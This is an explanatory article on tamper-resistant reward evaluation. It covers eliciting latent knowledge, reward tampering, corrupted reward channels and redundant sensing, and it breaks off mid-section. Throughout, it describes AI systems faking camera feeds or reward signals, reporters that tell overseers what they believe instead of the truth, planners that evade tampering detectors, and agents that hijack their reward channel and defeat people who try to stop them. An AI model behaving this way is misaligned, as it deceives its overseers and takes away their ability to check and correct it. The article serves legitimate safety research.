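# Tamper-resistant reward evaluation: can an evaluator separate tampered outcomes from genuine ones?

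## What does it mean to tell a tampered outcome from a genuine one?

Tamper-resistant reward evaluation is the AI safety problem of scoring what an AI system brings about so that the system cannot earn a high score by corrupting the measurements behind it. The problem comes up in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to take actions that bring it a high numerical reward, and wherever software chooses actions by their predicted results. In both cases, a function called the evaluator turns evidence about the world, such as camera footage, test results or a bank balance, into a number. A programmer may have written the evaluator, or a learning algorithm may have fitted it to examples of human judgement.

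The evaluator receives only evidence about the world, so the reward it assigns can differ from the one its designer would have wanted. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call these the observed reward and the intended reward. In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Moving diamonds into the area raises both rewards, while tampering with the count raises only the observed one.

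### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with another diamond, this one in a vault. The paper is from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which set out much of the theory on this subject. The vault has cameras and many actuators, but no human knows how to work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner leaves the job to an AI system made of several parts.

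One part is a learned predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. Humans judge whether such predicted footage looks good, and a second model, the evaluator, learns to imitate their verdicts. The last part is a planner, which searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage scores best. Nobody has to understand the chosen plan. This is useful because good plans may be too complicated for any human to follow, but it is also the source of the problem.

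Suppose an evaluator scores plans for protecting a diamond by looking at predicted camera footage. One plan locks the thief out, while another lets the thief in and feeds the cameras yesterday's recording. The predicted footage shows the diamond on its pedestal in both cases. If the two clips are identical, an evaluator that receives only the clip has to give both plans the same score, however good it is. To tell the plans apart, it needs information from the plan itself, from another sensor, or from inside the predictor.

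Christiano and colleagues hope to tell tampered outcomes from genuine ones by using information inside the predictor. They argue that to forecast correctly what a hijacked camera will show, the predictor must contain, in some form, the information that the camera no longer shows the room. They call such information latent knowledge and aim to extract it. Their argument is intuitive and isn't backed by a formal definition of "knowledge".

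### What counts as tampering

Tampering means making the measurements indicate success without achieving the intended goal. An outcome is genuine if it looks good because the system achieved that goal.

The definition also covers cases where nobody touches the cameras. If a thief leaves a glass replica on the pedestal, the cameras still record the light in the room accurately, but their purpose is to show whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues give a longer list for the case where the cameras watch people and the goal is to keep those people safe. The stored data may not come from the camera, the photodetectors may fail, or the camera may work but point at a moving picture, lifelike automata, or actors trained to look happy. In each case, the usual causal chain from what is being measured to the reading has broken, and the footage looks normal only because something else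 made it look that way. The evaluator needs to distinguish the expected history from all the others, but it doesn't need to identify which of these happened or how.

The definition also does not include intent. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. A blind search through action sequences can meet both conditions without representing anything like deceit.

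The same paper divides tampering by its target. The agent may alter the reward function, for instance by rewriting the scoring program so that it always returns the maximum. It may be able to do this even from inside a game, since some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. The agent may instead corrupt the information that reaches the function, as the looped recording does. The problem of telling tampered outcomes from genuine ones is mostly about corrupted inputs, because rewriting the program disables the evaluator.

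Tampering is different from a badly chosen goal, though people often confuse the two. Suppose the owner rewards the vault for keeping the diamond on the pedestal, and the winning plan fills the building with concrete. The diamond is safe and the cameras were accurate until the end, so the owner needed a better goal rather than better instruments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, has one case of each kind. In one environment, based on a boat race from the video game *CoastRunners*, the reward function itself is wrong, and a boat can keep collecting reward without racing properly. In another, the agent should water tomatoes, but its reward depends on what it observes, and one cell transforms the observation. An agent that stays in that cell gets the maximum observed reward whatever the state of the tomatoes.

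Researchers have never agreed on terms for this distinction. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classifies both environments as "reward gaming". A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) kept that term for exploiting a mistake in the reward function and used "reward tampering" for interfering with the process that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues also leave gaming out of their subject. By contrast, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, treat measurement tampering as one kind of specification gaming. That fits the broad use in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), where the term covers any exploiting of the literal reward specification against the designer's intent. One case that is hard to classify is a plan that holds up an odd pattern, which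 the camera records accurately but a learned evaluator mistakes for a diamond. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* counts such adversarial inputs as gaming, though the owner ends up with a high score and no diamond, just as he would after tampering.

Tampering also needs to be distinguished from random sensor error. A camera might freeze on an old frame one night in a thousand, whatever happens in the vault. Every plan carries the same small risk of a freeze, so a planner that works from predictions gains nothing by looking for one. Using several independent cameras, or several nights of footage, will also average the error out, whereas a tamperer can falsify all the readings together. The two overlap when a plan can change the error rate. If overheating the room makes the photodetectors fail in a way that favours the vault, a plan that overheats the room is tampering. An owner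 who runs a thousand trials and keeps the ones with the best recorded results will also select errors that happened to improve those results, even though no plan caused them.

### Why search finds the fakes

A failure that is rare among all plans can make up most of the plans a planner selects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 random plan in 1,000 fakes the camera feed, 1 in 1,000,000 protects the diamond, and every other plan ends with an empty pedestal on camera. A million random plans then contain about 1,000 fakes and one genuine success. All 1,001 look good on camera, and 99.9% of them are fakes.

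Somebody who inspected plans at random would find that the cameras were accurate 99.9% of the time. That figure would be correct but useless to the owner, because the planner discards every plan that looks bad, including nearly all the plans on which the cameras are accurate.

Now add a detector that rejects some share of the fakes and never rejects a genuine plan.

| Share of fakes the detector catches | Fakes left for each genuine plan | Fakes among the plans that pass |
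|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 99% |
| 99% | 10 | 91% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% |

If a random plan is a fake with probability t and genuine with probability g, and the detector catches a share d of the fakes, then the share of fakes among the plans that pass is t(1 − d) / (t(1 − d) + g). This share depends only on the ratio of t to g and the detector's miss rate, 1 − d. A planner that draws more plans at random finds a good-looking one sooner, but that plan is just as likely to be a fake. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes the same comparison when it locates the danger in cases where tampering with sensors is easier than achieving the goal. If the ratio were reversed, so that 1 plan in a billion faked the feed and 1 in a million protected the diamond, only about one good-looking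 plan in a thousand would be a fake, even without a detector.

This arithmetic also affects how to read experimental results. Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random tampered case as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector ranks 99% of fakes as more suspicious than every genuine plan, but scores the remaining 1% no differently from genuine plans. Its AUROC is 0.99 plus half of 0.01, or 0.995, which is nearly perfect. In the vault it still leaves ten fakes for every genuine plan. A stricter threshold does not help, since it removes genuine plans and the remaining fakes at the same rate.

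All these figures overstate the detector's performance because they assume that the planner chooses plans without regard to the detector, which therefore misses a fixed share of the fakes. A planner rewarded for getting past the detector has a reason to concentrate on the fakes that the detector misses.

### Three questions

The question "Can an evaluator tell tampered outcomes from genuine ones?" combines three questions, and answering one may do little to answer the others.

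The first question is whether a discriminator exists, meaning an efficient procedure that identifies which of two mechanisms produced a good-looking prediction. Efficiency matters because tracing every photon and every line of code in the vault would always give the right answer, but no planner could do this for millions of candidates. If no efficient procedure can separate the two mechanisms, more training data will not produce one.

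Suppose one does exist, perhaps a number inside the predictor that is positive whenever the forecast depends on a hijacked camera. The second question is whether the owner can find it among what may be billions of unlabelled numbers. The owner can have a trusted set, a collection of cases in which the overseers know that no tampering took place. Roger and colleagues describe how one might arise when a developer first trains a system to imitate human demonstrations, which people understand, and only later optimises it for reward, after which its behaviour may become hard to decipher. But many different rules fit a trusted set perfectly, including one that merely states what a human would conclude from the footage.

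The third question is whether the discriminator still works once something optimises against it. Suppose the owner has found a number that indicates tampering when positive, and rejects every plan that makes it positive. The planner then searches for plans that keep the number negative and still produce a picture of a diamond, and some of those may fake the feed by a route that the number never tracked. A good record on a fixed set of examples doesn't show that the discriminator would catch such plans. Roger and colleagues state that they put no optimisation pressure on their detectors, and they propose tests with agents that have an incentive to evade detection. An ordinary coding model rewarded for passing unit tests can be in the same position as the vault's planner if it can edit the tests.

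### Worst-case and typical-case aims

ARC wants a solution that holds in the worst case, by which Christiano and colleagues mean a way of training a model to report what it knows, no matter how training has shaped its internal workings. They judge proposals with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where that method would produce a model that gives bad answers. The situation can be unlikely, but if it is logically consistent and physically possible, the proposal fails and the builder starts again.

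Other rules keep the game from becoming hopeless or trivial. The breaker has to show an unambiguous failure, in which the diamond has left the room, the predictor's own forecast depends on that fact, and the answer is still that the diamond is there. The builder may use only a little more computation than it would take to train the same system without any protection.

Christiano and colleagues want a solution that works even in the worst case, mainly because of timing. They fear that a method which depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart humans could break down soon after that stops being true, with little warning and no time to develop a replacement. Such a failure is also hard to notice, since a successful fake looks like a success. There is a practical reason too, because researchers can test an idea against simplified cases on paper much faster than they can build it. They accept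 that owners should install many independent sensors, but they do not want safety to rest on a measure that would at best happen to work. They regard a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own vault as dangerous and unstable. Still, in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

The standard may well be stricter than safety requires, because training does not select evaluators the way a planner selects plans. A planner searches for plans that score well, so one bad plan in a million is a real threat if the planner can find it. Training does not ordinarily search for evaluators that will betray the owner, so if only one possible training run in a million would yield such an evaluator, the owner will probably never encounter it. Typical-case evidence is therefore more informative about whether training will find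 a good discriminator than about whether that discriminator will withstand a planner. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes theoretical work on the worst case, but it also welcomes experiments that might yield a pragmatic method for realistic large networks, even one that would not scale indefinitely.

A reliable but imperfect detector would still help a lot in the vault example. Catching 99% of fakes cuts the number that get through a hundredfold. If better cameras also make fakes a hundred times rarer, the two measures together reduce the hypothetical ratio from 1,000 fakes per genuine plan to one fake per ten genuine plans. This calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently, which is doubtful because the plans that beat the better cameras are probably the subtle ones that a detector would miss too.

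The number of alarms is itself a useful warning. Among a million random plans, the 99% detector would flag 990 fakes and let 11 plans through, and an owner who saw 990 alarms would know not to trust the 11. The owner can rely on this warning only while the planner has no incentive to avoid setting off the alarm.

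## Why do labelled examples not settle the question?

Suppose the vault's predictor does contain an efficient test for tampering, and the owner hopes to find it by training a model on cases that people can label. These may include a trusted set and some clumsy tampering that everybody notices. The labels give the right answers for those cases, but they don't determine how the trained model will behave on plans that no overseer can follow, which are the plans the owner built the vault to use. Christiano and colleagues devote most of their 2021 report to this problem.

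### Two networks and two reporters

The baseline proposal attaches a reporter to the predictor. A reporter is a model that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. It shares the predictor's computation of what will happen and adds a new output stage. To train the reporter, the owner lets a weak AI system run the vault so that people can understand everything that happens, then uses people's answers to the questions as labels.

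To see what this training could produce, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network. Such a network has variables, arrows showing which ones depend directly on which, and probabilities for those dependencies. One variable may stand for "the diamond is in the room" and another for the voltage on a single wire. The predictor sets the variables for the earlier footage and the proposed actions to their known values, computes probabilities for the rest, and outputs its forecast of the next footage. Any latent knowledge of a hijacked camera must appear somewhere in those probabilities.

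The human's network has different variables. A person labelling a case looks at the footage and the actions, infers what probably happened, and answers using the variables the question is about.

A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human's. The predictor might have one variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond among those points and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's reasoning on them and outputs what a person would have concluded.

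| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the cameras work | safe | safe | safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| A thief covers the lens with an obvious photograph | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a flawless fake feed | no reliable label | stolen | safe |

Both reporters fit every reliable label, so they have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of them would be found by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network to reduce its loss. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains why with a list of questions and answers. If one false answer is marked as right, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the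 list, while "say what the questioner believes" still does. Removing the mistake makes both rules fit the list again, so the labels still don't separate them.

If the owner ended up with the simulator and used its answers to score plans, the planner would again gain by fooling a human.

Christiano and colleagues admit that real networks will be messier than this. They defend the simplification by arguing that a predictor could work this way at least sometimes, and that a method meant to hold in the worst case must still work when it does. The example also assumes that a correct translation exists, so it tests only whether training will find it.

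### Better labels

One remedy is to collect labels that the simulator would get wrong. A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will answer "safe" and be penalised, while the direct translator will answer "stolen".

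But a better simulator would avoid the penalty. It could check all hundred weaknesses using only the human's network, and match the operator's labels as well as the translator does. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands, such as a way of corrupting a memory chip under conditions that look harmless.

The owner might then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest and effective. They object that gradient descent may discover useful regularities with far less computation than any process of experiment and explanation that humans can follow, and the builder in ARC's game has only a small amount of extra computation. Even if the builder used it to make the humans as well informed as possible, a simulator of those humans would fit all their labels and miss whatever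 the humans had not yet learned.

A more speculative scheme, imitative generalisation, searches directly for the change to the human's network that most improves its predictions. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the best network may have no variable for "diamond". In that case, people who adopted it would predict the footage very well but could not read off where the diamond was. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching such a network to familiar concepts.

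### Penalising the simulator

If labels can't separate the reporters, their internal structure might. Training could minimise L(r) + λC(r), where L(r) is the share of labelled questions that reporter r gets wrong, C(r) is a penalty on its structure, and λ is the penalty's weight. With perfect labels, L is zero for both reporters, so training favours the one with the smaller C.

If people mislabel a share e of the cases, and the simulator reproduces every mistake, the translator scores better only when λ(C<sub>simulator</sub> − C<sub>translator</sub>) is greater than e. So the designer needs a penalty that is reliably larger for the simulator, by more than the labelling error rate.

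Penalising complexity is a natural way to try to favour the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate, while the translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. If the reporter has to answer just one question, the translator has even less to locate. But the simulator's size depends only on the human, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units and the translator has 100 for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's physics and ordinary objects. With three layers the translator is far simpler, but with eleven or more the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example is unrealistic and could not grow for ever, but they think other mismatches between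 human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

Penalising computation time seems more promising, but it can still fail when the predictor is very large. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator must redo inference in the human's network. A bigger predictor does more inference for the translator to reuse, so this advantage might grow with scale. The counterexample is a predictor with, say, 10<sup>13</sup> variables, where almost any answer depends on a great many of them. Looking them all up could take longer than simulating a person if the training questions require only easy human inference. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them, and the translator and simulator may both fail to decode an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would give the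 translator a lasting speed advantage, and they left this for further work.

A refinement penalizes the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait for the finished footage, in case the thief's fake screen later rips and reveals the theft. But a careful thief might rig the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. At that point the predictor's state already determines what people will believe, but not what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either the truth or the human's belief will answer "safe" and receive a smaller penalty than an honest one.

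Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across cases. For example, two break-ins might be nearly identical, except that a reflection reveals the fake screen in one of them. A reporter that answers "stolen" only where the reflection is visible looks suspicious. Training on many such comparisons would penalise a reporter that treated each case separately. Because the reporter could not predict which cases would be compared, giving consistent false answers might take more computation than giving true ones.

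To defeat this proposal, a false story must pass all the checks and be easy to produce. Christiano and colleagues think that a passing story probably exists, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. In practice, people also rely on a preference for simple explanations when several accounts are consistent. The checks depend mostly on the human's model, so the effort of satisfying them need not grow with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, cheating would then take less effort than translating. They describe this argument as "very far from watertight", and it is noticeably weaker than the one against penalising complexity, because nobody has exhibited a false story that is easy to produce and passes the checks.

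### What the prize contest added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) offered money for new training strategies that would force the breaker, who looks for counterexamples, to think of a new one. Entrants had to cope with nine unfavourable conditions at once, or argue that some were impossible or contradicted each other. For example, the human's network is arbitrarily simpler than the predictor's, and direct translation takes arbitrarily much computation. The predictor's network nevertheless has a short description, just as a few physical laws can describe an enormous simulation.

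That short description matters for a proposal in the 2021 report to penalise a reporter that works with many different predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a hired Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon, since anyone who "translates" it just as fluently is making things up. A simulator can pass the test by storing a copy of the predictor's description and answering nonsense whenever it is given a different predictor. The copy takes little space if the description is short.

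The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its contest, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. ARC reported that most entries explored approaches it had also considered.

One common type of entry rewarded reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's state. Two cases can have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and has been stolen behind a fake feed in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers. So the owner could reward variation in the answers, or sensitivity to changes in the predictor's internal state.

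A reporter can satisfy this rule by using the state as a random seed. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who watches a clean clip is 98% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter turns the predictor's state into an arbitrary number from 1 to 100 and answers "stolen" if the number is 1 or 2. Its answers vary between cases with identical footage, are sensitive to the state, and match the human's uncertainty, but they are unrelated to whether anybody took the diamond. On the labelled cases the human is certain, so the randomisation changes none of the reporter's answers and doesn't reduce its accuracy.

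Several entrants tried to exclude random answers by requiring the reporter's answers to help another AI system perform a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter can meet this requirement with a code, giving whichever answer conveys the information the other system needs, true or not, wherever a human would be unsure. Entrants responded by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other, which makes a code much harder to compute. ARC replied that the footage always leaves some facts undetermined, including whether tampering occurred, and that a reporter might still encode information in its answers about those facts. ARC called this a substantive extra pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to proposals whose counterexamples depended on it.

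Another entry proposed penalizing answers that change abruptly between similar states of the predictor. Suppose a thief commits a series of thefts, raising a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe" on the tenth attempt, though the events in the room are almost the same as on the ninth. The penalty would catch this, provided that similar events produce similar states inside the predictor. But if the predictor stores the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state while completely reversing the facts, so the direct translator's answers would jump more than the simulator's.

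These counterexamples vary in what they assume. The random-seed counterexample needs only conditions that earlier ones had already used, so ARC gave the best entries in that family an honourable mention rather than a prize. To counter the entries that won prizes, ARC had to assume something further about the predictor or about what is easy to compute. This is limited progress, because it narrows the circumstances in which training favours the simulator.

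### Rewards as evidence about a goal

An agent that uses its rewards to learn what it should want faces a similar ambiguity. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. Suppose its owner sends a large reward whenever the diamond is safe. The agent may infer that the owner wants the diamond safe, or that sending the reward satisfied the owner. All its past rewards fit both hypotheses.

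Further rewards will not refute the hypothesis that the reward signal is the goal. If the agent hijacks the reward channel while the diamond is gone, it receives a high reward, as the hypothesis predicts. If the owner notices and sends a low reward, that fits the hypothesis too. This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one about the reporter. One reliable label on a fake that deceived the observers is enough to tell a direct translator from a simulator of those observers, but the agent learns about its goal only through the reward channel. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent has an incentive to intervene in the provision of its own reward.

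For this incentive to end in a hijacked channel, several things have to be true:

- The agent learns its goal from observations and plans ahead in an environment it does not fully know.
- It considers the hypothesis that the signal is the goal, and does not start with an overwhelming bias against it.
- Testing the hypothesis costs it little compared with what it could gain.
- Its actions are varied enough for some of them to give it control of the signal.
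- It can defeat people who try to stop it.

Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises a doubt about whether trained models optimise for reward at all. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, and the trained model might just have a set of habits for guarding diamonds, with no representation of reward. The argument would not apply to such a system, because it concerns agents that plan towards an inferred goal.

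Another reply is to build the right interpretation into the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe "direct learning" agents, which try to optimise the intended reward and treat data from the user as evidence about it. They show that, if the data stay private to the agent and some further conditions hold, the agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative, and faking them would work against that goal.

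de Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, makes a related point about reward and value in general. On this view a reward signal informs an agent about value much as a retinal image informs it about distance, and manufactured reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that a person can discount once they know its source. Both replies work if the agent already treats the signal as evidence of something beyond it. Whether an agent would come to do so from rewards alone is exactly what Cohen and colleagues dispute, so the replies are better read as advice to designers than as refutations.

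Whether the assumptions about power hold depends on the deployment. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, accepts that the assumption about varied actions fails for a system with a restricted set of actions, but adds that internet access could make many more available. It also compares stopping an advanced agent to beating AlphaGo at Go.

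Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways of avoiding the problem, but have concerns about them. The agent could care only about the near future (myopia), imitate people, or avoid risk. It could also choose at random among fairly good ordinary actions instead of taking the best one (quantilisation), or infer its goal from how people behave (inverse reinforcement learning).

### Possible failures and likely ones

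A counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) game only has to describe a possible world in which a bad reporter does at least as well as the direct translator by the strategy's own standard. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which deals mostly with extra sensors and new experiments, explicitly claims only that its failures are possible and does not estimate their probability. The contest rules likewise allowed that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

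A counterexample shows what would actually happen only if our world is like the one it describes and training produces the simulator. For the baseline proposal, training might not produce the simulator even in the imagined world, because the simulator and the honest reporter score equally well in training and gradient descent could settle on either. The argument against penalising complexity is stronger on this point, because in its imagined world the penalty favours the simulator.

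The nine contest conditions are also hard to satisfy together. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all nine would hold only 13% of the time. The real conditions are surely correlated, because a huge predictor makes several of them more likely. Most counterexamples also need only a few of the conditions. Still, a strategy that fails in ARC's game could work on every network people actually train.

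Many people expect that it will. Christiano and colleagues find the baseline plausible at first sight. The predictor already understands the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that understanding into words. A simulator would have to ignore that understanding and reconstruct human reasoning from the footage. For a predictor whose concepts resemble human ones, the translator could be simpler and faster, so ordinary training, which tends to favour simple solutions, would help the owner. Christiano and colleagues report that people who are optimistic about alignment often seem to hold some version of this view, with interpretability research as a possible backup.

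The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also argues that a system made honest early in training may not stay honest, because its predictor may acquire a whole new way of predicting. Optimists commonly expect honesty to last because each later step needs only a small update to the translation, while switching to simulating a human would be a bigger change. ARC illustrates the problem with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules and form travelling patterns called gliders. A predictor might begin by tracking cells and later start tracking gliders, giving the new method little weight at first. The reporter would then need an entire second translation. If simulating a human is easier than that, the reporter might translate whatever the predictor represents as cells and simulate a human for the rest.

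This reply also depends on how demanding the alternatives are relative to each other, which theory does not establish. Christiano and colleagues finished their report unsure whether eliciting latent knowledge involves a fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical ones, and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In 2026 Anthropic still listed it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. Experiments can measure how often reporters trained on easy cases give true answers on harder ones, at least when the experimenters have another way to know the truth.

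## Can redundant or independent measurements expose tampering?

An owner who doubts one camera can install a second, weigh the pedestal, or send somebody to look. Extra measurements help if tampering that corrupts some of them leaves others intact. The number that must stay intact depends on what the owner can assume about the corruption, and a formal model makes this dependence precise.

### What the reward signal alone can reveal

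*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action takes the agent. Every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The paper adds a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes and can differ between states, so that O(s) = C<sub>s</sub>(R(s)).

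In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing elsewhere. The robot sees only the observed reward O and knows neither C nor the true reward R. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the whole environment from the start, and its worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the environments it might be in.

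A "no free lunch" theorem shows that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function subtracts its input from 1 before applying C<sub>s</sub>. These two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both environments. Its total true rewards in the two environments therefore add up to t over t steps.

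Suppose an agent can stay in room A, where it observes a reward of 1, or room B, where it observes 0. The signal may be right, or it may be reversed in both rooms. An agent that always stays in A loses nothing if the signal is right and 1 per step if it is reversed. An agent that chooses a room by coin toss at every step loses 1/2 per step on average in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. More experience doesn't help, because the agent observes the same rewards in both cases.

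The theorem isn't surprising, since it allows observed and true reward to have no connection, but it shows that any guarantee needs an assumption about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have secured some "safe" states, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They reject the obvious assumption that observed reward is always close to true reward, because the case of the robot in the shower violates it.

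Even then, an agent that relies on the reward signal alone can do almost as badly as before. Everitt and colleagues consider one agent that maximises observed reward and another that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state, stay in any state, and find high rewards in many places. For some sets of possible environments, both agents still have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

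The second agent fails because it eventually settles on whichever state looks best to it. With just two corrupt states, there can be another environment with identical observed rewards in which the chosen state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. This weakens the advice to build agents that treat reward as evidence about a goal. Such an agent has no incentive to fake its reward, but it can still settle on a state whose reward is false because it cannot recognise the error.

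### Asking from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other observation that could contradict an inflated reward. Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn about a state without being in it. For example, a robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. In the formal version, the agent receives a report about a randomly chosen state, or a blank if it cannot observe that state from its current one. Whether the report is corrupt depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the report, not on the state the report describes.

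Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach every state can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from a safe state.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition works by majority vote. At most q reports are wrong, so more than q are right, and the right ones all agree.

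In one example, the agent can get a report on the vault from any of five rooms. The diamond is gone, so the vault's true reward is 0, but corrupt rooms report 1.

| Corrupt rooms | Reports | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (right) |
| two | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (right) |
| three | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 (wrong) |

Five observers are enough when at most two can be corrupt, because most of them are then uncorrupted. If three can be corrupt, the owner needs seven. An agent that has only five and knows that three may be corrupt can't resolve the last row, because the reports fit both an empty vault with three corrupt rooms and a full vault with two. A single safe room would show whether the vault is full, whatever the other rooms reported.

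The tampering succeeds because the three corrupt rooms give the same false report. If they had reported 1, 0.7 and 0.4, the two matching reports of 0 would make 0 the only value consistent with at most three corrupt rooms. Unrelated faults are easier to outvote than tampering, which can falsify every reading in the same way. Five cameras that feed one recorder give much weaker protection than the theorem's five rooms, since one break-in at the recorder corrupts them all. An owner who counts cameras without checking what they share will set q too low.

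Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only if no risky state is corrupt, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues think other sources of feedback can do better. Stories about good and bad behaviour can describe any state and may reach the agent almost anywhere, so it can learn about one state from many others. A supervisor can carefully evaluate a situation while the agent is back in a secured laboratory, so the agent gets the feedback in a safe state. Watching a supervisor act is less dependable, because the supervisor's actions mostly reveal the value of states a few steps away, and the agent may be able to learn about the state that matters only from corrupt states.

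These results concern corruption on the way to the agent. If the supervisor misjudges the vault, the agent receives the same wrong verdict in every room, and the flawless fake feed that defeats human labels would also defeat a careful laboratory evaluation. The model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions can't alter the corruption function. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent can change the corruption, for example by building a "delusion box" around itself.

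Learning may also be slow. The bound in the proof contains the factor A<sup>2D</sup>, where A is the number of actions and D is the expected time to get between the two most distant states. With four actions and D = 10, that factor alone is about a trillion. The bound is derived for an agent that moves at random, so a better explorer might need far less time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

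Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, which here means choosing at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If good states are plentiful and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps regret below about 0.06 per step. They tested this on a small grid with four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged a true reward of 0.009, while a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.77. With only one goal tile, the same agent averaged 0.05. In the vault, where fakes far outnumber genuine plans, a quantilising agent would almost always pick a fake.

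### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method for neural networks. Their agent learns from approval, a score that a supervisor gives an action after considering its long-term consequences. The agent therefore only needs to maximise approval at each step and has no reason to plan ahead.

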